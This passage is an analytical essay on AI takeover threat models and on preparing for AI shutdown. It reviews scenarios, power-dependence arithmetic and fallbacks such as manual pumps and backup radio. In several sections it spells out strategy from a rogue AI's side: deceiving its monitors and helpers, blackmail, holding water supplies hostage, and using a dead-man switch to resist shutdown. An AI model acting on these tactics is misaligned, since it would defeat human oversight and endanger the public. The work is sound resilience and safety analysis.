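His answer holds for economic growth but not for self-sufficiency. An economy in which robots did 19 of every 20 tasks and people did the other one could grow enormously, but if that task was keeping the power on, the economy could stop within days of people dying. Fast industrial growth would therefore not prove that AI could manage without people, though it would provide more money and machines for automating the last task.

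The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that in earlier forecasts of this kind, growth stays explosive only if each extra machine adds as much output as the one before. If it adds even slightly less, growth eventually slows. That is correct in the long run, but an AI could have all the robots it needed before growth slowed much. Suppose that output is proportional to the stock of machines raised to the power 0.9 instead of 1. After the stock had grown tenfold, the growth rate would have fallen by only about a fifth, ignoring wear (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79).

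The weakest part of Binder's case is his starting assumption that AGI can do all physical work. He reasons that an AI able to do every remote job, including engineering and animation, would have the spatial skills to control a robot. If that is wrong, or if robots wear out as quickly as Lee fears, his doubling times don't apply. If it is right, Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and a hundred million robots looks too long. Binder's estimate is therefore useful for judging how fast the last stage would go, but it gives little indication of when that stage would start.

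### Machines the size of bacteria

An AI might also become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. Cotra imagines a very intelligent AI in a data centre that directs people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Eventually the AI's own code might run inside bacteria-like machines that could copy themselves within hours from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This route would need no chip factories, and people would get no warning of it from counting robots.

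Living things show that fast copying is possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites duckweed, which can double its mass in under two days, and the bacterium *Vibrio natriegens*, which can double in under ten minutes. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman uses similar comparisons to argue that a machine economy could copy itself every few months. He expects waste heat to be one of the hardest limits on Earth, because the planet can release only so much heat into space.

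These examples make copying look easier than it would be for an AI. A single bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram, doubling every ten minutes, would become a tonne of bacteria in about ten hours if the food didn't run out. The fastest doubling times come from laboratories where people supply warmth and rich nutrients. Bacteria also can't repair a transformer or run a language model. The AI would need organisms that did useful work, or a way to think without chips, and nobody knows how to make either.

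Some proposals stay closer to ordinary biology or engineering. A commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* suggests breeding great quantities of small creatures that multiply as quickly as fruit flies, then merging them into larger biological robots through something like metamorphosis. An engineer who commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests shrinking the machines instead. A tool a fifth of the usual size has a fifth as far to move, so many processes finish in a fifth of the time. Nobody has built such a miniature machine shop, but he estimates that one could copy itself in about five weeks and later build full-sized equipment. He acknowledges that ovens and electric motors don't speed up in the same way.

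The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley objected to the engineer Eric Drexler's plans for machines that assemble products molecule by molecule, arguing that mechanical fingers would be too fat for such a small space and that atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs didn't use fingers like that, and that cells already build proteins with molecular machines. Cells prove that some such machines can exist, but cells work in water with a limited range of chemicals, so they fall far short of making whatever an AI might want.

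Lee thinks that a clever enough AI would probably find a suitable technology, but that developing it might take decades. He compares human bodies with birds. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some ways, but engineers still can't build a machine that is as efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Cotra thinks nobody can confidently call the microscopic route very unlikely, because nobody knows how quickly an AI much smarter than people could invent new technology.

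Thinking faster may not help as much as she expects. Suppose that designing such an organism takes 200 rounds of experiments, and each round takes two weeks because cells have to grow. One laboratory running them one after another would need nearly eight years, however fast the AI analysed the results. Better predictions could reduce the number of rounds, and many laboratories could work in parallel, but until the organism worked, the AI would still need people or robots to run the laboratories and keep the power on.

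## Takeover while AI still needs human labour

An AI that needs people to repair its power lines could still rule over them. Around 1900, about a thousand senior civil servants, nearly all of them British, governed more than 200 million people in British India. Indians grew the food, paid the taxes and made up about two thirds of the army. British rule could not have survived if they had all stopped cooperating at once, but most had families to feed and no way to coordinate. India became independent in 1947, after decades of strikes and boycotts and a world war that left Britain nearly bankrupt.

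An AI in Britain's position would not quite have achieved a takeover, because people could still reverse its control. It would have to keep its workers cooperating until robots could replace them, which Cotra forecasts would take about ten years and Lee forecasts would take fifty. In the meantime, it could pay people, deceive them, threaten them or take control of services they need.

### Paying and deceiving people

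Most of the people an AI needs already work for pay. A copper miner in Chile doesn't know which data centre will use the copper, and a lorry driver doesn't ask who owns the diesel. Tens of millions of people may help sustain today's AI systems, but a rogue AI would not have to recruit them as long as their employers sold to anyone with money.

An AI attempting a takeover would need human allies to do what the law reserves for people, such as opening bank accounts and signing leases. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes in his 2022 essay "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined" how AIs could give their allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. A handful of allies might be enough. The technicians hired by these allies would think they worked for an ordinary, rather secretive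 company.

The wages would not be a great obstacle. In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, enough to pay 15,000 people $100,000 each for a year. Spending the money is riskier than stealing it, because banks have to check who their customers are and where large sums come from. A chip supplier might also wonder why an unknown company wanted 10,000 servers.

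An AI could lose everything it had bought if the police discovered that it was the real owner. *Property and Political Power* (Claassen, 2021) describes how rich people in liberal democracies rely on the state to protect their property rather than defending it themselves. An AI that owned data centres through its allies would rely on the same courts and police, who would seize the buildings once they learned of the arrangement. The AI also couldn't pay people with money that had lost its value. After a plague or a continent-wide blackout, repair crews would want food and medicine instead, which the AI would have to find.

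Deception can require even fewer people. An AI still inside its developer's data centres has to deceive only the staff who monitor it and the managers who could shut it down, and it only needs them to do nothing. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a committee of ten votes 6–4 to keep using an AI that some researchers think is working against them.

Secrets are hard to keep when many people know them. If each person who knows a secret has a 2 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others, five people have an 82 per cent chance of keeping it for two years, while fifty people have only a 13 per cent chance. An AI would therefore do better to deceive its helpers than to tell them its plan, because they can't reveal a plan they don't know about.

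People may still notice something odd, but that won't necessarily stop the AI. OpenAI's staff noticed agents misbehaving weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Deception is most likely to fail if people check an AI's reports using equipment it doesn't control, such as an electricity meter that a technician reads by hand. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the AI designs much of the system that monitors it.

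### Threats and hostages

Blackmail works on a few people at a time. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, and one frightened executive could keep a whole data centre open. But a victim has a strong reason to go to the police, and each additional victim makes it more likely that someone will. The AI in *AI 2027* might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only when it is extremely sure of getting away with it.

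Forcing a whole workforce to cooperate is much harder, but it has happened. In August 1944, about 7.6 million foreign workers and prisoners of war, most of them there by force, made up roughly a quarter of Germany's workforce. German factories kept producing weapons until the last months of the war.

Those workers had human guards. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, who can refuse orders. An AI without armed robots would also need human guards, and some way to control them. It might need fewer than Germany did, because the cameras and earpieces that Cotra and Lee imagine an AI using to direct unskilled workers would also let it watch every worker all day.

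Forced labour is also badly suited to maintenance. Prisoners who built V-2 rockets sabotaged some of them even though the SS hanged people for it. A technician who hates the job can leave an electrical connection slightly loose, and it may overheat weeks later. The AI would have to work out whether this was sabotage, carelessness or bad luck, and if it punished the wrong technician, it would lose a worker it needed.

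An AI that already controlled a city's power or water could threaten everyone there at once. The public would only have to leave it alone, but the utility's staff would still have to work for it by maintaining the equipment. The first threat would reveal its hostility to everyone, so the AI would be wise not to make one until it could survive the response.

Karnofsky imagines AIs with a headquarters where they run servers and factories, and with enough weapons and human allies that governments hesitate to attack them, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. An AI's threat to cut off a service fails if people can restore the service without the AI, or if carrying out the threat would hurt the AI more than giving way.

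### Who can hold out longer

When an AI controls a city's water and the city controls the AI's electricity, each side has something the other needs. In 1962 the sociologist Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed a rule for such relationships: A's power over B rests on B's dependence on A. B is dependent if it wants something that A controls and can't easily get it elsewhere. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* give his definition of an advantage:

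A's power advantage over B = B's dependence on A − A's dependence on B

If both depend heavily on each other, the advantage may be close to zero, but each can still do the other great harm.

An AI might depend heavily on people in general but hardly at all on any one person. If one person in 1,000 were willing to work for it, it would have about 8 million candidates worldwide. That is less than half of what an AI would need if it required 20 million workers, but 800 times what it would need if it required 10,000. This estimate ignores skills and distance, but it shows why a boycott that almost everyone joined could still fail. Workers have more power when they organise, because the AI then can't replace one with another. Emerson listed organising among the ways the weaker side can improve its position.

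Endurance times give a rough measure of dependence in an emergency. Suppose a city's tanks hold three days' water and an AI controls the pumps. The AI runs in a single nearby data centre with two days' diesel. It stops the pumps and says it will restart them only if the city promises never to shut it down. The city refuses, cuts the data centre's power line and turns back the fuel lorries.

The data centre goes dark after two days, and the city has one day left to get the pumps working by hand. It avoids running dry if

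fuel time + restart time < water time

If restarting takes 12 hours, the left side is 2.5 days and the city has half a day to spare. If restarting takes two days because nobody has practised, the city still defeats the AI but has no running water for a day.

Now suppose the data centre has its own generators and can run for 30 days without deliveries. The city's water runs out 27 days before the AI's electricity, so the AI now has the advantage. The city has to give in, disable the generators or find water elsewhere.

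| Water | Data centre's electricity | Who runs out first |
|---|---|---|
| Three days in tanks | Two days of diesel | The AI, by one day |
| Three days in tanks | 30 days of its own generation | The city, by 27 days |
| Crews can run the pumps by hand indefinitely | 30 days of its own generation | The AI, after 30 days |

In the last row, the AI can no longer use the water supply as a threat, however good its generators are. Instead of storing a month of water to outlast the data centre, the city only needs crews who know how to run the pumps and a way to disconnect the pumps from the AI's commands.

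The example overstates the city's strength in one respect. An AI with copies in 20 data centres would lose only a twentieth of its computing power if one of them shut down, while the residents have only one water supply.

A city's dependence on infrastructure may make an AI's threat to cut off its water look more convincing than it is. The technicians who maintain the AI's data centre probably live in the city. If the AI cut off the water, they would leave or fall ill, and nobody would service the generators. Officials who knew this might conclude that the AI was bluffing. Suppose that carrying out the threat would kill 2,000 people, while giving in would lead to 500 deaths because of what the AI did next. Refusing would then lead to fewer expected deaths if officials put the chance of the AI going ahead below 25 per cent.

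The AI could make its threats more credible by making them smaller. Cutting off one district for six hours would barely inconvenience the AI's technicians, and it could do the same again the next day. The AI could also remove its own choice, for example with a program that stopped the pumps whenever it failed to send an hourly signal, so that shutting it down would cut off the water. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, showed that giving up the freedom to back down can strengthen a threat. Doing so can also cause a disaster that nobody wants, for instance if a broken cable interrupts the signal.

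Governments face the same difficulty. An AI might not believe a president who threatened to black out the whole country, because the blackout would kill the president's own citizens. A threat to disconnect one data centre is much easier to believe because few people would suffer.

### Three stories about takeover

Accounts of AI takeover usually focus on how the AI wins and pay less attention to who keeps its computers running. Asking what the AI still needs from people at each stage makes these accounts easier to compare.

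Karnofsky's AIs are only about as capable as people, but there are a great many of them. He uses Cotra's estimates for an AI built around 2036, which might take 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run. The computers that trained it could then provide

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

of AI work, which is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each. At first, these AIs need people for almost everything. Companies build and power the computers because the AIs earn them money, and the AIs mostly behave well while their numbers grow.

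The AIs then need somewhere safe from shutdown, which a human ally can own on paper. People also help them make robots and weapons, sometimes without knowing that the robots have hidden back doors. Karnofsky expects the AIs to buy more computers and build factories as they expand, so their headquarters would rely on the outside economy until those factories could make chips. Eventually, the AIs can overpower everyone else. He considers humanity defeated if AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of it, so the AIs might still have human workers after winning.

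He assumes that the AIs work together against people. If they didn't, people could ask some of them for help against the others, and the AIs would find it much harder to hide their headquarters.

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, a race between the United States and China leads to extinction, and a series of AI systems gradually comes to need people less:

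| Date in the story | What the AI still needs from people |
|---|---|
| September 2027 | Its developer's data centres, and managers who let it keep working |
| December 2027 | Officials who trust its advice and don't pull the plug |
| 2028 | Workers to build factories, following its detailed instructions through phones and augmented-reality glasses |
| 2029 | Permission to build in more places, since robots do nearly all the work |
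| 2030 | Nothing, so it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors |

The AI never has to force anyone to work, because people who have lost their jobs to AI move to the new industrial zones for very high salaries and company shares. They know that an AI is running the building site, but not what it plans to do with the factories. By December 2027 the AI could plausibly attempt a coup, but it prefers to gain influence through ordinary politics because people could probably still switch it off.

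The 2028 stage is the least convincing, because robot production reaches a million a month by the end of that year. That is 12 million a year, more than Denain and Rivière considered plausible even for the end of 2030. Kokotajlo and his co-authors assume that superhuman AIs manage the conversion of existing factories, which would help. If the robots took five years longer, the AI would need millions of human workers for that extra time, and any of them might find out what it was planning.

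Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a different story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable escapes from its developer and spreads a disease that causes cancer. People turn to AI for treatments and use robots to replace the workers they have lost. This keeps industry running until the AI has technology that lets it manage without people.

The disease makes people more dependent on AI, but it also kills some of the workers the AI depends on. The strategy works for Sable only if enough of them survive to keep the power stations and chip factories running. The same disease would be a serious mistake for an AI that misjudged how many technicians a chip factory could lose.

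### When killing people helps an AI

Even an AI that no longer needed workers might not kill everyone. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that if AIs with goals their developers never intended took over, about half of the people alive would die on average, and the chance of human extinction would be about 25 per cent. The paper describes itself as low-effort and the topic as very speculative, so its reasons are more useful than its percentages.

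Redwood Research gives three reasons why people might die:

- Killing them makes it easier for the AI to seize power or hold on to it.
- The AI's industry destroys the environment that people need, for example by boiling the oceans.
- The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it amounts to killing them.

Industrial expansion accounts for the largest share of the extinction risk, at about 15 per cent. An AI with complete power that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a side effect of building things. But it would need to care only very slightly to spare them. Keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually collect from space. Keeping the whole Earth in good condition would use more, though probably still less than a billionth.

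The notes put the chance that an AI would have at least this small motive at about 85 per cent. The motive could come from the AI's training, or from deals with other civilisations that would compensate it for keeping humans alive. Even with this motive, there is about a 20 per cent chance that it wouldn't be enough, perhaps because the AI was impatient or because several AIs were racing one another. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough to save people is therefore roughly 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70 per cent.

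One reader accepts the general argument but puts the chance that an AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent, rather than 85. The reader argues that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over. With 12 per cent, the same multiplication gives about 10 per cent instead of 70. Nobody has evidence that could settle the disagreement, because it concerns the goals of systems that don't exist yet.

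Killing people to gain power is more relevant to an AI that still needs workers. Redwood expects an AI's pursuit of power to kill about a quarter of people on average in worlds where industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, and considers deaths more likely if the AI is relatively weak. A powerful AI could make sure of winning without killing many people, while a weak one might have to wipe out most of its opponents and might also kill many people in failed attempts to take power.

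But a weak AI also needs the most human help. It would have reason to get rid of anyone who could shut it down, but it would often need the same people to repair substations, since an engineer who knows how to reconnect a data centre also knows how to disconnect it. Redwood mentions that sparing people might help an AI keep human allies during a transition. For an AI with few robots, this could be the main reason to spare them.

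Under Redwood's definition, an AI that gained its power through trade and mostly kept its promises would not have taken over. The definition therefore excludes some of the more peaceful ways people could lose control.

### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. They think governments and companies serve people reasonably well largely because these institutions need them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers, and the need for educated workers and willing soldiers helped persuade them to pay for schools and extend political rights. Companies need workers and customers. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60 per cent of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent.

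If AI did most work better and more cheaply than humans, governments and companies would have much less reason to look after people. Competition between companies and between countries would push them to replace workers with AI anyway. Parents and schools might also stop training children for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make AI more likely to replace human workers.

Governments that live off oil need little tax from ordinary people, and can use the oil money to keep powerful families and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments that live off AI profits to become less responsive to their citizens in the same way.

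A government that gets 80 of every 100 dollars of revenue from taxes on people's work would quickly lose most of its income in a general strike. If AI companies later paid 90 of every 100 dollars and the government gave every citizen an allowance, a strike would cost it at most 10 dollars in 100, while stopping the allowance could leave citizens hungry. In Emerson's terms, the state would depend less on its citizens and they would depend more on the state, even though nobody had attacked them and they might be richer than before.

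Protest would become less effective too. Soldiers sometimes change sides or refuse to shoot at a crowd, and governments have to allow for this. A government with automated police could worry about it less. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might also let governments predict and prevent unrest.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. Under relative disempowerment, people live comfortably but have less and less say in what happens. Under absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get food or housing in a very rich economy because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy. Companies might also stop maintaining the infrastructure people depend on if serving AI businesses paid better. A town could lose its water supply because the pumps were no longer worth repairing, even if no AI intended to harm the residents.

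### Owners, laws and votes

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people who lose their wages can still own things. If AIs don't earn wages, the income from their work goes to the people who own the machines. If AIs do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. AI advisers could also invest on people's behalf.

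Kulveit and colleagues mention an argument by Beren Millidge that owning wealth may not be enough to keep influence when an economy is growing very fast. English landowners were rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost influence to factory owners. If people owned 99 per cent of all wealth and their share grew by 10 per cent a year, while the 1 per cent controlled by AIs doubled every year, the AIs would have more wealth than people within eight years.

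Davidson's objection is a good reason to doubt that the growth rates would differ so much. He sees no competitive pressure for AIs to own property themselves, since people can let an AI make as much money as possible for them. The example works only if AIs come to control wealth of their own, or if the AIs that manage people's money start using it for other purposes.

Ownership would protect some people far better than others. Economists at the World Inequality Lab estimate that the poorer half of the world's population owns about 2 per cent of global wealth. Property owners would also become more vulnerable. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments loses their whole income if the state seizes them. Claassen's point about rich people relying on the state would then apply to everyone with property.

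Davidson accepts that most people could lose power in this way. He doubts that everyone would, because the few people in charge of the leading countries and AI companies would have honest AI advisers to warn them and could agree to stop. He guesses that everyone losing power while AIs do what their developers intend is about ten times less likely than a few people gaining nearly all power, or AIs with the wrong goals causing a catastrophe. If a few people ended up in charge, it would be a disaster for democracy but not an AI takeover.

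Another objection is that the law would protect people. In many countries, individuals are fairly safe from murder and theft even though each is far weaker than everyone else combined. AIs that traded with one another might want courts and property rights too. But a group can keep strict property laws for its own members and deny others their protection, as European settlers in North America did when they took land from Indigenous peoples.

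People could also vote to tax AI companies or keep human beings in charge of the police. Norway is an encouraging example because it remained a democracy after finding large amounts of oil in 1969, although it was already a stable democracy and still taxes its citizens heavily. Kulveit and colleagues worry that elections might continue while politicians relied on AI to draft and explain laws. Voters might then hold power only in name, like the British king, who has almost no say in how the government spends the taxes collected in his name.

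But kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his, and Parliament's side executed him. Jedlička (2026) makes a more general version of this criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks Kulveit and colleagues describe changes that reinforce one another but leave out the conflict and organised resistance that could slow or reverse them. He expects some of the greatest disruption to come before the most advanced AI arrives, as people react to what they think is coming.

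In October 2024, about 45,000 American dockworkers went on strike for three days, partly over automation, and the contract they won the next year prevents ports from introducing fully automated equipment. The employers gave way because ships couldn't be unloaded without the dockworkers. The dockworkers would have lost that advantage if they had waited until the cranes could operate without them.

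## Keeping shutdown affordable

A government can switch off a dangerous AI only while its citizens can live without it. People can therefore keep some control over AI by preparing to live without the AI systems they depend on.

Preparing fallbacks lowers C, the number of people a shutdown kills, so under the decision rule p × q × L > C, a shutdown is justified at a lower p, the chance of catastrophe. If an AI could kill all 8 billion people (L) and a shutdown is certain to stop it (q = 1), a shutdown that kills 800 million is worth it only if p is above 10 per cent. If fallbacks cut the deaths to 8 million, p only has to be above 0.1 per cent. Officials might be able to show that an AI has a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone even if they could never show that the chance is one in ten.

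What people need during a shutdown depends on which layer of technology they lose. If they lose only AI, they need another way to make each urgent decision, such as an older model, ordinary software or trained staff, and it has to take over before tanks empty or patients deteriorate. If they also lose computers and networks, they need pumps and switches that work by hand, paper records and a way to communicate over long distances. If they lose electricity and industry, they need ways to get clean water, food, heat and medicine without either, possibly for years. No modern country could provide that for everyone, so preparing for this last case can reduce deaths, but the shutdown would still do great harm.

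### Running power and water by hand

On 23 December 2015, hackers who had broken into three regional power companies in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers. The Ukrainian and American governments have linked the hackers to Russia. At one company in western Ukraine, operators watched a cursor move by itself as the hackers switched off one substation after another. The hackers also wiped computers, corrupted the devices that pass commands to substations and flooded a call centre with fake calls.

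The companies sent crews to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. But months later, the control rooms still couldn't operate many of the substations remotely, so staff kept working the equipment on site.

The fallback worked because the breakers still had manual controls and the companies employed people who knew how to use them. But the hackers had left the transformers and power stations intact, and there weren't many substations to visit. If a company has 20 crews and each restores one substation an hour, it can restore 50 substations in two and a half hours, but 2,000 would take more than four days. An AI that attacked a whole country's grid at once could leave the last districts without power for longer than their water supplies last.

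Water utilities can also fall back on manual control. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm went off, staff switched the pumps to manual, and customers kept their water.

No published estimate seems to exist for the cost of keeping a modern city's services ready for manual operation, but a rough one is possible. Suppose a city of a million people needs ten extra posts staffed day and night. With five people per post, at $100,000 each per year, that costs $5 million a year, or $5 per resident. The city would also need to buy spare parts and equipment with hand controls. It could then run for months without its automation, as long as it still had electricity.

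In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) recommends that infrastructure operators keep manual and older modes of operation, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He warns that if operators redesign a system so that it can't work without AI, its failures will be extremely hard to fix.

A fallback can also fail by being too slow. Late on 20 March 2025, a fire at a substation cut off part of the power supply to Heathrow, Britain's busiest airport. Two other substations could have supplied the airport, and the emergency generators for its most critical safety systems worked. But engineers needed 10 to 12 hours to reconfigure the airport's internal network and restart many systems before it could use the other supply. Heathrow closed for most of the next day, disrupting more than 1,300 flights. An inspection that checked only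 whether the airport had enough backup power would have missed this delay.

Jackson draws on *Normal Accidents* by the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with many closely connected parts, because failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Perrow thought another alarm or safety device could make this worse by adding parts that could interact. This is a reason to prefer simple fallbacks. A handwheel on a valve has far fewer ways to fail than an automatic system that switches between three power supplies.

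### Paper, radio and spare models

The aluminium company Norsk Hydro had to manage without most of its computers in March 2019, after hackers encrypted its files and demanded a ransom. It refused to pay. Staff worked from printed orders and ran some production lines by hand, helped by retired workers who remembered how to do the work manually. The attack cost the company tens of millions of dollars, and some plants worked well below capacity for weeks. In another 20 years, a company in the same position may have no retired workers who ever did the job without a computer.

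Norsk Hydro's staff could still telephone one another. If phones and the internet failed too, shortwave radio would be one of the few ways to send messages between continents, because its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and need no cables or satellites. Radio has helped in smaller disasters such as Hurricane Maria, when the American Red Cross brought amateur operators to Puerto Rico to help send news of survivors to their families.

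*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that a worldwide backup communications network would cost about $5 million. Ten large stations would transmit across oceans, and 4,000 smaller sites would each have a receiver, backup power, a laptop and a printer. Eighty per cent of the world's people live within about 40 kilometres of one of the proposed sites, roughly a day's journey without a vehicle. The equipment could last for decades if its owners kept it unplugged and tested it regularly.

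Each site would have to serve about 1.7 million people, so most people would get their instructions second-hand. The sites also couldn't reply at first. An AI or a human enemy with a transmitter could get false instructions printed at all 4,000 sites, so the sites would need secret codes, delivered in advance, to verify messages.

If only the AI layer fails, an organisation needs a second model that it has already tried on its own work. Hugging Face had to find one while it was investigating the attack of July 2026. A hospital could prepare in advance by sending 5% of its routine cases to a backup model each week and comparing the answers. A server that can hold a trillion-parameter model costs several hundred thousand dollars. If it draws 10 kilowatts, its electricity costs about $9,000 a year at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. It would keep working for as long as it had power and spare parts.

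The backup could have the same dangerous flaw as the model it replaced, so for the most urgent decisions, fixed rules or trained people are safer. In Jackson's household example, someone who lets an AI agent manage their money should keep a second bank account that the agent can't reach, so they can still pay their bills if the agent empties or locks the first. He also mentions a suggestion that governments should ban autonomous agents from some parts of critical infrastructure, so that people never lose the existing way of doing those jobs.

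### Food stocks and farming without factories

Switzerland requires companies to keep three to four months' reserves of staples such as wheat, rice, sugar and cooking oil. Together with reserves of fuel and medicine, these cost each resident roughly 10 to 15 Swiss francs a year through slightly higher prices. The reserves would be less useful if lorries stopped, because most people don't live near the warehouses. Food stored at home avoids that problem, and since 2025 the European Union has encouraged households to keep enough essentials for three days.

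Food stocks that last for years are much harder to justify. Denkenberger and his co-authors reject them as too expensive, and point out that buying so much food would take many years and make existing malnutrition worse. After the first few months, people would have to grow food without diesel or factory-made fertiliser.

Cuba had to do something like this after 1989, when it lost most of its imports of Soviet oil, fertiliser and pesticides. Farmers trained oxen to replace tractors, and people in Havana planted vegetables on empty land. Even so, the average Cuban's food intake fell from about 2,900 kilocalories a day to under 1,900 by 1993, and more than 50,000 people developed a nerve disease that doctors linked to poor diet. Cuba avoided mass starvation, but it still had some electricity and fuel, and it could import food.

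Denkenberger and colleagues have a plan for a much greater loss than Cuba's. Farmers would plant beans and peas to add nitrogen to the soil, spread wood ash as fertiliser, and choose crops with many calories per hectare, such as potatoes and yams. To clear forest without chainsaws, they would cut a ring of bark from each tree and burn the tree once it had died and dried out. Horses and cattle would pull cars, and ships would use sails.

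The plan assumes yields of about 1.3 dry tonnes per hectare a year, roughly what farmers managed before industrialisation. The world's 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would then produce about 2,100 million tonnes a year, and feeding everyone an all-grain ration would take about 1,870 million. Seed, pests and spoilage could easily use up the margin of about 12 per cent. City people would also be learning to farm by hand while they were hungry, so the plan includes testing the instructions on people with no training. The plan would cost about $30 million, including the radios, the tests and agreements about where people would move.

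Other kinds of emergency food need factories. Richards estimates that if all American ethanol plants, breweries and paper mills switched to making sugar from wood, they could supply about half of the country's calories over a year. In practice, he expects only about three months' worth of food. He also recommends designing and testing factories for edible bacteria before a disaster. All of these factories could keep people alive if an AI killed their crops, but they would be useless if the power grid were shut down.

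### Is it better value than AI safety research?

Denkenberger and his co-authors also ask whether spending on these preparations would do more good than spending the same amount on making advanced AI safe. They measure good by how much of humanity's long-term potential is saved, meaning everything people might achieve over thousands or even billions of years. They built two versions of a probabilistic model, which draws random values for each uncertain input thousands of times and records the range of results.

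The first version relies partly on a poll at a 2018 conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The second uses the judgements of Anders Sandberg, a co-author. The inputs below are averages.

| | First version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per year that nearly all industry stops worldwide | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Long-term potential lost if it does | 16% | 7% |
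| Share of that loss that preparation would prevent | 40% | 3% |
| Cost of preparation | $30 million | $50 million |
| Years that preparation stays useful | 25 | 20 |
| Confidence that the next dollar does more good than on AI safety | over 99% | 99% |
| Confidence that the last dollar of the budget does | 88% | 50% |

Multiplying the averages in the first version gives a saving from preparation of about half a per cent of humanity's long-term potential (0.3% × 25 × 16% × 40%). In Sandberg's version, the saving is about 0.004 per cent, less than a hundredth as much. I leave out the smaller disasters that stop a tenth of industry, which both versions also count.

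The confidence about the next dollar is so high largely because few people had worked on the problem. The model assumes that the good done by each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. Before 2021, the preparations had received less than $100,000, so the next dollar would do about 300 times as much good as the 30 millionth. AI safety research, by contrast, starts from an assumed $3 billion. Reversing the result for the next dollar required setting seven inputs in the first version, or four in Sandberg's, to pessimistic values at the same time.

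This is a good argument for spending the first few million dollars, but weak evidence about whether to spend more. The poll's respondents had just heard a presentation on the subject, and nobody can measure how much of the long-term future a disaster would destroy. Denkenberger works for an organisation that promotes these preparations, although two of the four authors have also published on AI safety. The estimates for AI also predate ChatGPT.

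The model also leaves out the possibility that preparation could make it easier to stop a rogue AI. The paper mentions that people might cut off the world's electricity themselves for this purpose, but its probabilities come from solar storms, electromagnetic pulses, cyberattacks, wars and pandemics. Preparation may therefore be worth more than the model estimates. But a company that knew people could survive a shutdown might take more risks with its AI. The paper considers a similar problem, that backup plans could make people less careful about protecting the grid, but assumes that this has no effect on average.

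### Could defences hold against a much cleverer AI?

An AI that wanted to prevent a shutdown could attack the fallbacks first. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest that people could still build useful defences against a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because it too would have to obey the laws of physics and mathematics. They present this as a hypothesis to test, and they don't expect any defence to be perfect.

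In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, Alice and Bob move their secret keys offline, shield their equipment so that it leaks no radio signals, and adopt codes designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random numbers as long as the message, which they share in advance and use only once. Alice shifts each letter by the next number on the list. A four-letter coded message could mean OPEN or SHUT, depending on the list, and without the list AIvan cannot work out which, however intelligent it is.

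The mathematics is sound, but people make mistakes with it. In the 1940s, Soviet officials reused some of their one-time pads, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of secret messages. AIvan could also steal the list or persuade Bob to hand it over.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion often fails and can expose the persuader, and that important actions can require several people's approval. If an AI must persuade all five guards and has a 10 per cent chance with each, its chance of success is one in 100,000. This assumes the guards decide independently, but a forged order from their boss might fool all five at once.

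Requiring several approvals could backfire if officials applied the same rule to a shutdown. If all five people had to agree to stop the AI, it would need to persuade only one to refuse, and it would have a 41 per cent chance of succeeding. Letting any one of the five stop it would be safer, but would cause more false alarms, which a city can tolerate only if it has good fallbacks.

Critics object that people far less capable than a superintelligence have already beaten some of these defences. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear plant that had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a memory stick. Critics also doubt that engineers could test and improve defences fast enough if AI improved quickly. An AI might need to kill only 1 per cent of people to frighten the rest into surrendering, and it could do so using chemical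 plants, weapons, water supplies or hacked vehicles. If it invented a weapon nobody had imagined, defences against known weapons might not help at all.

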